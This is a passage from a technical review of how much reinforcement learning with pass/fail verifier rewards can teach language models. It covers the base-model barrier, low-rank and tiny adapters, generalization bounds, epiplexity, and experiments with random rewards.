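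This is a strong practical reason to doubt that direct search will find very unlikely answers. Wu and colleagues try to go further and prove that a correct answer below the threshold will stay below it. If the model never samples the answer, they reason, its probability can grow only when training pushes failing answers down and the freed probability spreads over everything else. They show that this growth is at most a factor of

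exp(2ηTK)

for an answer of T tokens after K updates of step size η. The limit is far too loose to settle the matter. With 1,000 tokens, 100 updates and a step size of 0.001, it allows the probability to grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. The proof works only by fixing the length of the answer and the number of updates and then letting the threshold shrink to zero. It also leaves out the effect of rewarding other correct answers that depend on the same weights.

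Practical support can change during training because the attempts come from the current model. If an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand for any reason, the verifier can start to reward it.

### The base model barrier

A more exact result comes from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They study a setting simple enough to allow a count of how many verdicts a learner needs:

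- Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position.
- The verifier gives a 1 only if the whole answer matches.
- The model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the text so far. Training changes the weights, but the features stay frozen.
- Some choice of weights scores every correct next token at least γ higher than any wrong one, as long as the tokens before it are correct. The weights and features have a limited size, so a larger γ means a more clear-cut task.

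Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, and the goal is to raise this to 1 − ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a form of policy gradient needs about this many verdicts:

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

For each prompt, the learner tries an answer from its current model. If that fails, it searches by drawing up to about 1/α more answers, half of them on average from the base model and half uniformly at random. If it finds a correct one, it makes that answer more likely. Each search uses about 1/α verdicts. Only about 1/γ² searches are necessary, because every correction moves the weights closer to a choice that works for all prompts. The 1/ε term comes from the number of prompts the learner needs to see before its error rate falls to ε.

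With α = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 12,000 verdicts. If the base model is ten times less likely to find the answer, this rises to 102,000. Both numbers are manageable, which supports the optimistic half of the reweighting view, that RLVR can efficiently turn occasional success into reliable success.

If the base model does no better than chance, however, it guesses the whole answer correctly with probability k^−N, so the search term becomes k^N. With ten possible tokens and an answer 20 tokens long, that is 10²⁰ attempts, and every extra token multiplies that number by ten.

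The same problem limits the average error over all prompts. To reach an error rate of 5%, training must succeed on all but about 5% of the prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore use the base model's likelihood quantile, the probability of a correct answer that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. If the base model is at chance on 10% of prompts, the likelihood quantile for a 5% target is k^−N, however good the model is on the rest.

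They also prove that, in the worst case, no other learner can do much better with the same base model and verdicts on complete answers. Better pretraining does not easily remove this limit. For the hardest tasks in this setting, any pretraining method needs about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples to lift the likelihood quantile above chance. With slightly more, ordinary gradient training already reaches an error of about ε, so reinforcement learning has little left to improve.

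An experiment with a linear model matched this prediction. The prompts were clustered around 32 centres, and each answer had 128 tokens, with 32 possible tokens at each position. After pretraining, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹² at four of the centres. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. It improved the model's answers at centres where the initial probability was higher, but made no progress at those four.

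### Feedback on partial answers

The barrier disappears if the verifier also grades partial answers accurately. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu consider a verifier that reports, after each token, whether the answer so far matches the correct one. The task is then like opening a combination lock whose dials click at the right number. If the lock has N dials with k numbers each, a thief needs at most Nk tries, compared with up to k^N without the clicks. For a 20-token answer with ten possible tokens at each position, the maximum falls from 10²⁰ tries to 200.

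The number of verdicts needed for training falls to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² at worst, and can be lower if the base model usually gives the correct next token a good probability. The base model now only has to continue a correct beginning by one token, rather than occasionally produce a complete correct answer. In the experiment, this kind of process reward raised the average probability of a correct answer at the four centres where outcome rewards had brought no improvement.

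Such a verifier is hard to build because it must recognise whether a partial answer is likely to lead to a correct one. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. For tasks with a pass/fail reward, the ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that the base model would pass if it continued from there. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a generator with exact scores can sample from the filtered model one step at a time. Drawing complete answers and keeping those that pass samples from the same model, but can take exponentially more tries. If half of the base model's probability at each of H steps goes to options that lead to failure, drawing complete answers takes about 2^H tries per success, while working step by step takes about two tries per step.

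Computing these scores exactly is usually infeasible, so developers train another model to estimate them. Its errors can build up over a long answer. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a relative error of δ in the scores distorts the final distribution by an amount that grows like δ√H, where H is the number of steps. An error of 1% could become serious after around 10,000 steps. They address this by letting the generator delete steps and try again, which stops many kinds of error from building up.

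### How far the theorems reach

The exponential barrier depends on there being only one correct sequence of tokens, but most verifiers accept many. On an AIME problem, for instance, a model that writes any working and then guesses one of the 1,000 possible answers will pass about once in 1,000 attempts, however long the working is. The relevant α is the total probability of all the texts that pass, which need not shrink exponentially as texts get longer. Passes by guesswork may not teach the model good reasoning, but they show that length alone does not make a task infeasible. The barrier is more relevant to long programs and formal proofs, where a lucky guess at the end is not enough.

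Frozen features are another large simplification, because RLVR on a real network usually changes the layers that compute the features. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the possibility that problems the base model represents quite differently come to share features during training, or that the model loses features it needs elsewhere.

The proof that no learner can do better uses a task designed so that success on one prompt doesn't help with any other. Each prompt has its own separate features for the unknown part of its answer, and that part is random. The task is more like the random secrets that Tan and colleagues planted in training data than like mathematics or programming, where the same methods work on many problems.

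The main theorem also assumes that the learner searches with a fixed base model, whereas ordinary RLVR draws its attempts from the model as it improves. For that case, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a weaker guarantee that covers a share of prompts roughly equal to the base model's average pass rate. This share is a minimum, so training may also succeed on the remaining prompts.

None of this rules out transfer between prompts, which the derivation of the filtered model also omits because it treats each prompt separately. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻¹⁰, too low for direct search to be practical. But if each step also appears in easier problems, RLVR can reinforce it there. Once the model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the hard problem about once in 1,000 attempts,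 even if it has never passed that problem. Ordering tasks in stages is one way to exploit this. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for some of the few new solutions they found, in which RLVR seemed to combine fragments that the base model could already produce separately.

The base model already had all ten steps, so a defender of the reweighting view could say that the view still holds. But this makes the limit much weaker. If "what the model can already do" includes every combination of its existing skills, it could include a long proof that no one has found, as long as the model can already do each step.

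## The view that a few well-aimed bits are enough

R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on the AIME contest from at most about a megabyte of pass/fail verdicts. Optimists about RLVR accept such counts but think some bits are more useful than others. Reward supplies very few bits compared with pretraining, but they are about how to succeed at the task rather than how to predict text. If a model already knows most of what a task requires, those few bits may be all it needs to improve quickly.

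### Signal and noise

Suppose a model starts every maths problem with either algebra or trial and error, and picks each half the time. Algebra leads to a pass 60% of the time and trial and error 20%, so the overall pass rate is 40%. Always using algebra would raise it to 60%. Recording which method is better takes only one bit.

A worked solution contains that bit, mixed in with many others. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text in language-model datasets averages around 1 bit of surprisal per token, so a 200-token solution carries about 200 bits. One of them records the choice of algebra. Most of the others concern wording, layout and the details of this particular problem. SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole solution, because nothing in the text marks which parts led to success.

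Suppose the model learns from verdicts, and a single adjustable score controls its choice of method. The policy gradient raises the score by half the advantage after an attempt with algebra and lowers it by half the advantage after an attempt by trial and error. With a baseline of 0.4, the average change is 0.1 in favour of algebra, but the standard deviation is 0.22, so one attempt is weak evidence. Averaging over 100 attempts cuts the standard deviation to 0.022, less than a quarter of the average change. For a choice that doesn't affect the verdict, such as writing "so" or "hence", the changes average out to zero.

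Morris and colleagues suggest that this separation of signal from noise lets reinforcement learning work with much smaller updates than SFT. Tan and colleagues' addition experiment fits this idea, since SFT stored more information about particular examples than GRPO did at similar accuracy.

The argument also predicts that reward will produce large but narrow gains, concentrated on whatever the verifier checks. Next-token training improves a model a little at almost everything because text covers so many subjects.

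The argument gives a good reason to think that bits from reward are worth more than bits from text, but it does not show how much more. The policy gradient points towards a higher pass rate only on average, and any one estimate can be very noisy. A long attempt contains thousands of irrelevant choices, and the verdict can depend on trivial things, such as whether the model put its final answer in a box.

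### Tasks too far from the base model

Optimists concede that a few bits can only produce a change that takes few bits to specify, so no realistic number of pass/fail verdicts would teach a model English from scratch. They argue that earlier game-playing systems needed so much practice because they started with almost no knowledge and had to learn everything from reward, whereas a language model starts with most of the knowledge it needs.

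Some tasks are still too far from what ordinary pretraining teaches. Web pages, for example, contain few records of someone working through a long software task one command at a time. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, which trains the model to predict the next token in text that resembles the task.

Mid-training makes later pass/fail results more informative and reduces how much the model's behaviour still has to change. If it raises the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the number of episodes needed to get one bit falls from about 5,500 to 12. The smallest change in behaviour that would remove all failures, measured by KL divergence from the base model, falls from 16.6 bits to 6.6.

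With this concession, the optimists agree with Ord that most of a model's knowledge has to come from training on every token. They still differ over how much a capable model can gain from the small amount of information that reward adds.

### Training on a model's own successes

SFT on a model's own passing answers looks like a good test of the argument. It can use the same tasks and verifier as RLVR, but it trains the model to predict every token of each answer it keeps. If bits per token were decisive, SFT should do much better than RLVR. Optimists say it does worse, because next-token prediction mixes the signal about success with much more noise.

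In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a clear advantage for GRPO, a policy-gradient method, over SFT. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on counting puzzles with whole-number answers. For SFT, Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 100 puzzles from the base model and kept the correct ones. GRPO also drew 19,200 answers, but always from the current version of the model. On 300 new puzzles, the base model scored 67.3%. After training on puzzles of mixed difficulty, the SFT model scored 69.6% and the GRPO model scored 78.8%.

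GRPO beat SFT by 8.4 points when both trained on easy puzzles, even though SFT processed nearly four times as many tokens. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for SFT on each set of puzzles and only one for GRPO. The mix of examples may matter more. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed SFT set because the base model rarely solved them.

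Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They drew problems from a pool of about 860,000 and generated new answers from the current model in every round. Training only on the passing answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. A refined version, which corrected for changes in the model since each answer was generated and limited how much one batch could change the model, reached 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3%. Training only on passing answers improved the model faster at first, but GRPO eventually overtook it as the model's answers became less varied.

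The algebra example suggests why fresh answers matter. When the answers come from the current model, training on the passing ones is a policy gradient with a baseline of zero. Its average direction is the same as before, so irrelevant wording still cancels out. Without a baseline, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.30, so it takes 1.8 times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal, which is a substantial but manageable increase.

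A more serious drawback of a fixed set of answers from the original model is that it limits how far SFT can shift the model toward algebra. Algebra accounts for 75% of the passing answers, so SFT trains the model to use algebra 75% of the time and no more, which raises the pass rate from 40% to only 50%. If the improved model writes a new batch, 90% of the passing answers will use algebra, and in the batch after that about 96% will.

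Chaudhry tested this by running SFT for three rounds, with new answers each round. That recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, about 30%. GRPO generated new answers 300 times and also learned from failures, so the experiment cannot show which remaining difference mattered most.

The optimists' premise therefore holds for old answers but barely for fresh ones. Their explanation is also doubtful, because the success-only method that nearly matched GRPO still trained on every token of the answers it kept. The results are better evidence that learning from current attempts helps than that the policy gradient has any special property.

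### Low-rank adapters

If reward adds only a little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to hold it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide matrix with r rows. The number r is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

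Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. Rank-1 adapters did as well as training all 8 billion weights when each method had a suitable learning rate. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of several sizes followed almost the same learning curve as full training, and the models developed similar behaviors, such as going back over their work to check it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on large datasets, however, small adapters fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, which suggests they had run out of capacity.

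Tan and colleagues measured how much information an adapter can store by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and no general rule can help predict it, so any improvement must come from memory. On a small test model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full training. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter.

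How much an adapter stored depended on its placement as well as its size. In the small test model, adapters of about the same size stored about 3.1 bits per parameter on the layers that process each token separately and 2.0 on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Thinking Machines Lab also found that adapters on attention layers alone learned less well.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the 320,000 bits that Thinking Machines Lab allows for the whole MATH run. The success of rank-1 adapters is therefore expected under the one-bit ceiling, but it is a weak test because the adapters had far more room than they needed. The result does not show how small an update could be.

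### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues shrank the update much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts by splitting each weight matrix W into a set of directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. It keeps only the strongest few, and the update recombines them in fixed random ways:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the chosen directions, and the P matrices are the random recombinations. Training keeps all of these fixed and adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole update can be as small as one parameter.

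Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after GRPO trained 13 of its parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with an update of the same size reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%.

How much of this the training added is unclear, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text gives 76%, but the main results table lists 88.2% and gives 76.0% as the score of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Training 13 parameters added 15 points if 76% is right, but only about 3 if 88.2% is right, in which case SFT made the model worse. The table's untrained scores come from another research team, so differences in testing may explain some of the discrepancy.

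Results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on the hardest part of a mathematics dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of that gain, and 196 parameters achieved 87%. The untrained and fully trained scores here also come from the other team, but the gains are too large for a modest difference in testing to remove.

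The comparison with SFT is also limited, because Morris and colleagues trained the SFT models on solutions from the dataset rather than on the model's own successes. SFT therefore had to teach an unfamiliar style of writing as well as any useful method. The experiment shows that a tiny update can hold what GRPO teaches more easily than it can hold someone else's solutions, but not that SFT on fresh, self-generated answers would fail in the same way.

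An update of 208 bits is too small to store the answers to GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, since it leaves less than 0.03 bits per problem. The run made three passes through the dataset, with four attempts at each problem per pass, and so produced about 90,000 verdicts. Even if every verdict had carried a full bit, the final parameters could have kept only about 0.2% of that information. Whatever they stored must have helped with many problems at once.

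Most of an adapted model's ability comes from its frozen weights. Pretraining creates abilities that a few trained parameters can switch on or strengthen, and Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer of these parameters to get close to their best performance. Pretraining does not create extra room for arbitrary data. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on a randomly initialised network could memorise random tokens at least as well as adapters on a pretrained one, provided training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs.

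### Why a short update limits overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on its training problems for reasons that don't apply to new problems. A short update gives the model little opportunity to overfit, and this idea leads to a mathematical guarantee.

If a single update is chosen before anyone has seen the training problems, its accuracy on m randomly drawn problems will probably be close to its true accuracy, meaning its average over all problems of that kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured accuracy is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²).

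Training picks an update because it does well on the training problems, so luck may have influenced the choice. But if an update takes C bits to write down, there are only 2^C candidates. The chance that *any* of them looks too good by t is at most 2^C × exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The possible error grows with the length of the update and shrinks as the number of training problems increases. It does not depend on the number of weights in the frozen model.

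Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend this reasoning to models that answer at random and to updates of different lengths. For a pass/fail reward with n attempts at each problem, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

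The term 2 ln C accounts for the choice of length, and 1/√n accounts for chance in the model's own sampling. A 3-million-parameter adapter stored at 16 bits per parameter would give a "vacuous" bound, meaning one that guarantees nothing useful, even with 456,000 training problems, because the formula would subtract more than 600 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues therefore needed a much shorter update. They first used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They then trained a second copy, with a TinyLoRA adapter, to imitate the first by giving it feedback on each token of its own attempts. Finally, they rounded each of the small adapter's 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

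The table shows the size of each update and the resulting gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence. Each gap is the formula's value for 64 attempts per problem, plus 2.2 points to account for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems.

| Task | Problems in dataset | Update size (bits) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
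| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Even after subtracting these gaps, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the larger adapters they learned from.

An ordinary test measures how good a model is better than the bound does. Each training stage used at most 12,800 problems, less than 3% of the mathematics set. Testing the model on 4,096 problems it had never seen would give a guarantee accurate to within about 2 points. The bound is interesting because it shows that the shortness of the update alone rules out overfitting as the main source of the gain. Like an ordinary test, it applies only to new problems of the same kind.

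### Small updates and the reweighting view

These results are consistent with the view that reward only reweights existing abilities. That view predicts a tiny update, since it should take fewer bits to make a habit more common than to teach a new method. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model, so that only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. They also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

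Chaudhry's experiment supports the same conclusion. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. Training made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, but it did not increase the share of puzzles they could solve within 64 attempts.

Zhu and colleagues interpret their bound as evidence that training gave the model new capabilities. But the bound concerns average accuracy on single attempts, which would also rise if the model had merely become more reliable. For database queries, the model also had to put its answer inside particular tags, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

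Still, a small update can have a large effect. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, getting each step right half the time instead of 10% of the time brought a practically unsolvable problem within reach. If one shared adjustment could improve every step in this way, it might take only a few bits to store. Whether training has added abilities therefore depends on which problems the model can solve before and after, not on the size of the update.

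### Storing a change and finding it

The small-update experiments show only how many bits are enough to store an improvement. A learner can need far more attempts than that to find it.

Tan and colleagues planted eight-digit secrets in training data. Each secret contains about 27 bits, so even the 26-byte update could in principle hold several. GRPO still learned none of them, because the model never guessed one correctly.

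The number of episodes needed to find an update depends heavily on the pass rate. If all 208 bits of a 13-parameter update had to come from verdicts, even a perfectly efficient learner would need at least 208 episodes at a pass rate of 50%, about 2,600 at 1%, and more than a million at 1 in 100,000. The GSM8K run used about 90,000. By raising the pass rate, mid-training can therefore greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to find an improvement, even if the final update is no smaller.

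Training a small adapter directly can also give worse results. Zhu and colleagues found their short updates only after a much larger adapter had learned the task from about 100,000 attempts. The small adapter then made about 100,000 attempts of its own, with feedback on every token. When they skipped the larger adapter and trained the small one directly on verdicts, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. The formula allows for the larger adapter because it counts only the bits in the final update, not the information and computation used to find it.

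## Whether bits from the verifier measure what a model learns

A question that asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number already determines the answer. If X is the question and Y is the answer, then H(Y|X) = 0, so someone with unlimited computing power would gain no information from being told the answer. Yet for a well-chosen number of that size, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a human lifetime.

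Verdicts on mathematics have the same property. The question and the attempt together determine whether the attempt is right, so a correct verdict has zero entropy for an unlimited reasoner. The earlier figure of 0.08 bits per verdict at a 1% pass rate applies only to a learner that cannot work out the verdict itself.

Shannon information, the kind that entropy measures, does not capture everything a self-improving model can learn. Training is a computation, and by the data processing inequality, computation cannot add Shannon information about a source. In this sense, the trained model contains nothing that was not already in its pretraining data, its prompts and the verdicts. But in the same sense, a mathematician who proves a theorem of arithmetic learns nothing, because the axioms already contain every theorem that follows from them.

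### Information a limited learner can use

A measure of what the mathematician gains has to take computing power into account. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use one that Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from a family F of allowed predictors, such as all those that a network of a certain size can compute. Let H_F(Y|Z) be the lowest average surprisal of Y that any predictor in F can achieve after seeing Z, and let H_F(Y) be the lowest without seeing anything. The usable information in Z about Y is then

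I_F(Z → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|Z)

For example, two coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1, contain 1 bit of Shannon information about whether they differ, because they determine the answer. But a predictor that can only add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability does no better than 50–50, so the flips give it 0 bits of usable information. If the predictor also receives the product ab, which adds no Shannon information, it can get arbitrarily close to the full bit, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match.

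The inner layers of a network do this kind of preparatory processing, so training can raise the usable information about the answer without changing the Shannon information.

### Epiplexity

Usable information describes how well a limited learner can predict an answer. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much structure such a learner can extract from data. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to a dataset X and finish within T steps. Find the program P\* that minimises

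|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average surprisal of the data under it. The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the length of the best program. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the average surprisal under that program. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns in the data and time-bounded entropy measures the noise. A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that only repeats "01" has very little of either.

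Computation can increase both quantities. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy stays at 256 bits, but for an observer without the time to search for the seed, the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming such generators exist. But the new bits are pure noise, so a model can learn nothing useful from them.

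To show that computation can also create structure, the researchers trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depended only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule for updating the cells takes just eight bits to write down. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a result so simple that the models learned it quickly, and rule 30 produced one so irregular that they made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with longer training and absorbed far more structure than under the other two rules.

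The argument from the data processing inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A model's computing power is limited, so it can learn from the results of a long computation even when it already has the starting row and the rule.

The order of the data can also affect what a model learns, although it doesn't change the total Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, placing the final board either before or after the moves. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict but led the models to absorb more structure. After further training on two new tasks, the models that saw the board first did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead.

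Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. The theory proves only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, so the evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments. Those experiments trained models to predict tokens, using the correct tokens as targets. The results show that models can learn structure that Shannon information misses, but not that pass/fail reward is a good way to learn it.

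### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from rewards. Given only the rules and no human games, it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters.

The rules contain only a few thousand bits. If they are what AlphaZero had to learn about, the network can learn no more than that many bits about them, however many games it plays. Everything else it knows about openings, tactics and the value of pieces came from working out what the rules imply.

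With unlimited computing power, none of that knowledge would be necessary, because a short program could follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose the best move. Finzi and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale with rule 54. Models that predicted intermediate rows did worse than the others until they had enough computation. They then probably learned to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply.

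AlphaZero is weaker evidence about pass/fail rewards. It looked ahead before each move, and training taught the network to imitate the moves this search preferred and to predict the winner. Each game therefore supplied many detailed targets, and self-play supplied an opponent of equal strength. So AlphaZero does not show that one verdict per episode is enough, though it does show that a learner can get strong play out of short rules by computation, just as a machine-checked proof of an open problem can come from long-known axioms.

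### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that training sometimes improves a model even when the verifier's verdicts are worthless. In the conference version, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Shao and colleagues also saw gains of 15 to 20 points or more when they rewarded incorrect answers.

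A fair coin toss has a full bit of entropy but shares no information with the correctness of the answer. Counting the entropy of the verdicts would therefore give these runs the maximum score for information, while the useful amount was zero. (Rewarding wrong answers is different, because the software has to know which answers are wrong.)

The effect does not hold for all models or tests. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest. Researchers disagree about the cause.

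Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update. The incentive then stops at 60% for a token that starts at 50%, but at 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%. This could favour habits that are already common, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, so clipping cannot explain all the gains.

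Contamination is another possible cause, since the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Contamination is consistent with the weak results on newer problems, but it does not explain the finding by Mao and colleagues that some models improve on newly generated problems.

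Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because a distilled Llama model also gained from random rewards, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model did not. The Qwen result shows that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. The Llama result is less persuasive, because both the original Llama model and the teacher model used for distillation show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

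Chen and colleagues base their own explanation on the quality of the attempts. If n of the G attempts in a group are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before any division by the standard deviation. Random rewards give them zero on average, so the expected loss, or "damage", is also n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the damage is 4 when eight attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues add that once most attempts are correct, a smaller share of the damage comes from rewarding wrong ones. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards.

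The formula helps explain why scores fluctuate less for strong models. But the damage is also 1.75 when only two attempts are correct, and losing less of a useful signal is not the same as improving, so the account doesn't explain where the gain comes from.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question whether some of the gains are real. They compared the scores in several papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies in some of them, including *Spurious Rewards*. A base model can score too low if the test prompt does not suit it, and training can then recover the missing points without improving the model's mathematics. This could account for much of a gain, but it does not explain why random rewards fix the problem for some models and not others.

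### Equal scores, unequal gains

Mao and colleagues tested how the effect depends on the starting model. They used OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. They generated 1,000 new arithmetic word problems and set aside 200 for testing. In each run, the model made four attempts at each of 500 problems, for a total of 2,000 verdicts. They did four runs from each checkpoint with true rewards and eight with random ones.

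| Checkpoint | Starting score | True rewards, mean (best) | Random rewards, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% (2.0%) | 1.0% (2.0%) |
| 462 billion tokens | 3.5% | 5.3% (8.5%) | 3.0% (4.5%) |
| 839 billion tokens | 3.5% | 31.1% (55.0%) | 3.0% (4.0%) |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% (90.5%) | 6.8% (13.0%) |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 40.3% (77.5%) |
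| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% (100%) | 13.8% (23.5%) |

The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%. With true rewards, the earlier one gained 1.8 points on average and reached 8.5% in its best run, while the later one gained 27.6 points on average and reached 55% in its best run. At a pass rate of 3.5%, a verdict carries 0.22 bits on average, so a calculation based on the test score would have predicted the same amount of information for both. The later checkpoint evidently had abilities that its starting score did not reflect.

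The two models may not have been equally good at the start of training, though. The test recorded only the answer each model produced by always choosing the most likely token, while training used random samples. The later checkpoint may have passed more often in those samples, which would have given it more informative verdicts.

Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for the highest average performance that a checkpoint can attain within a training budget, using any procedure from an agreed set. In symbols,

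Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A of E[J(A_B(θ₀))]

where θ₀ is the checkpoint, B the budget, A a training procedure and J the final performance. "Sup" means the highest value that the procedures can reach or approach. The average result of training with random rewards gives a lower limit on the reachability of a checkpoint without feedback about correctness.

They prove that such feedback is absent when a coin flip determines every reward and the software never uses the verifier. Changing the answer key then leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, so any improvement must come from the model, the prompts and the training procedure.

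Averages are important here because the random runs varied so much. Five billion tokens into mid-training, four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, while two ended at 5% or below. Over all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards was only 3.7 points, and at four of them the average score fell. True rewards raised the score by 76 points on average. (The two kinds of run also differed in one other setting, a small extra term in the random runs' updates.)

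### The same attempts and the same coin tosses

To separate the effect of the learner from the quality of its attempts, Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later. They had each checkpoint generate a fixed set of attempts, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times.

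| Author of the attempts | Learner | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
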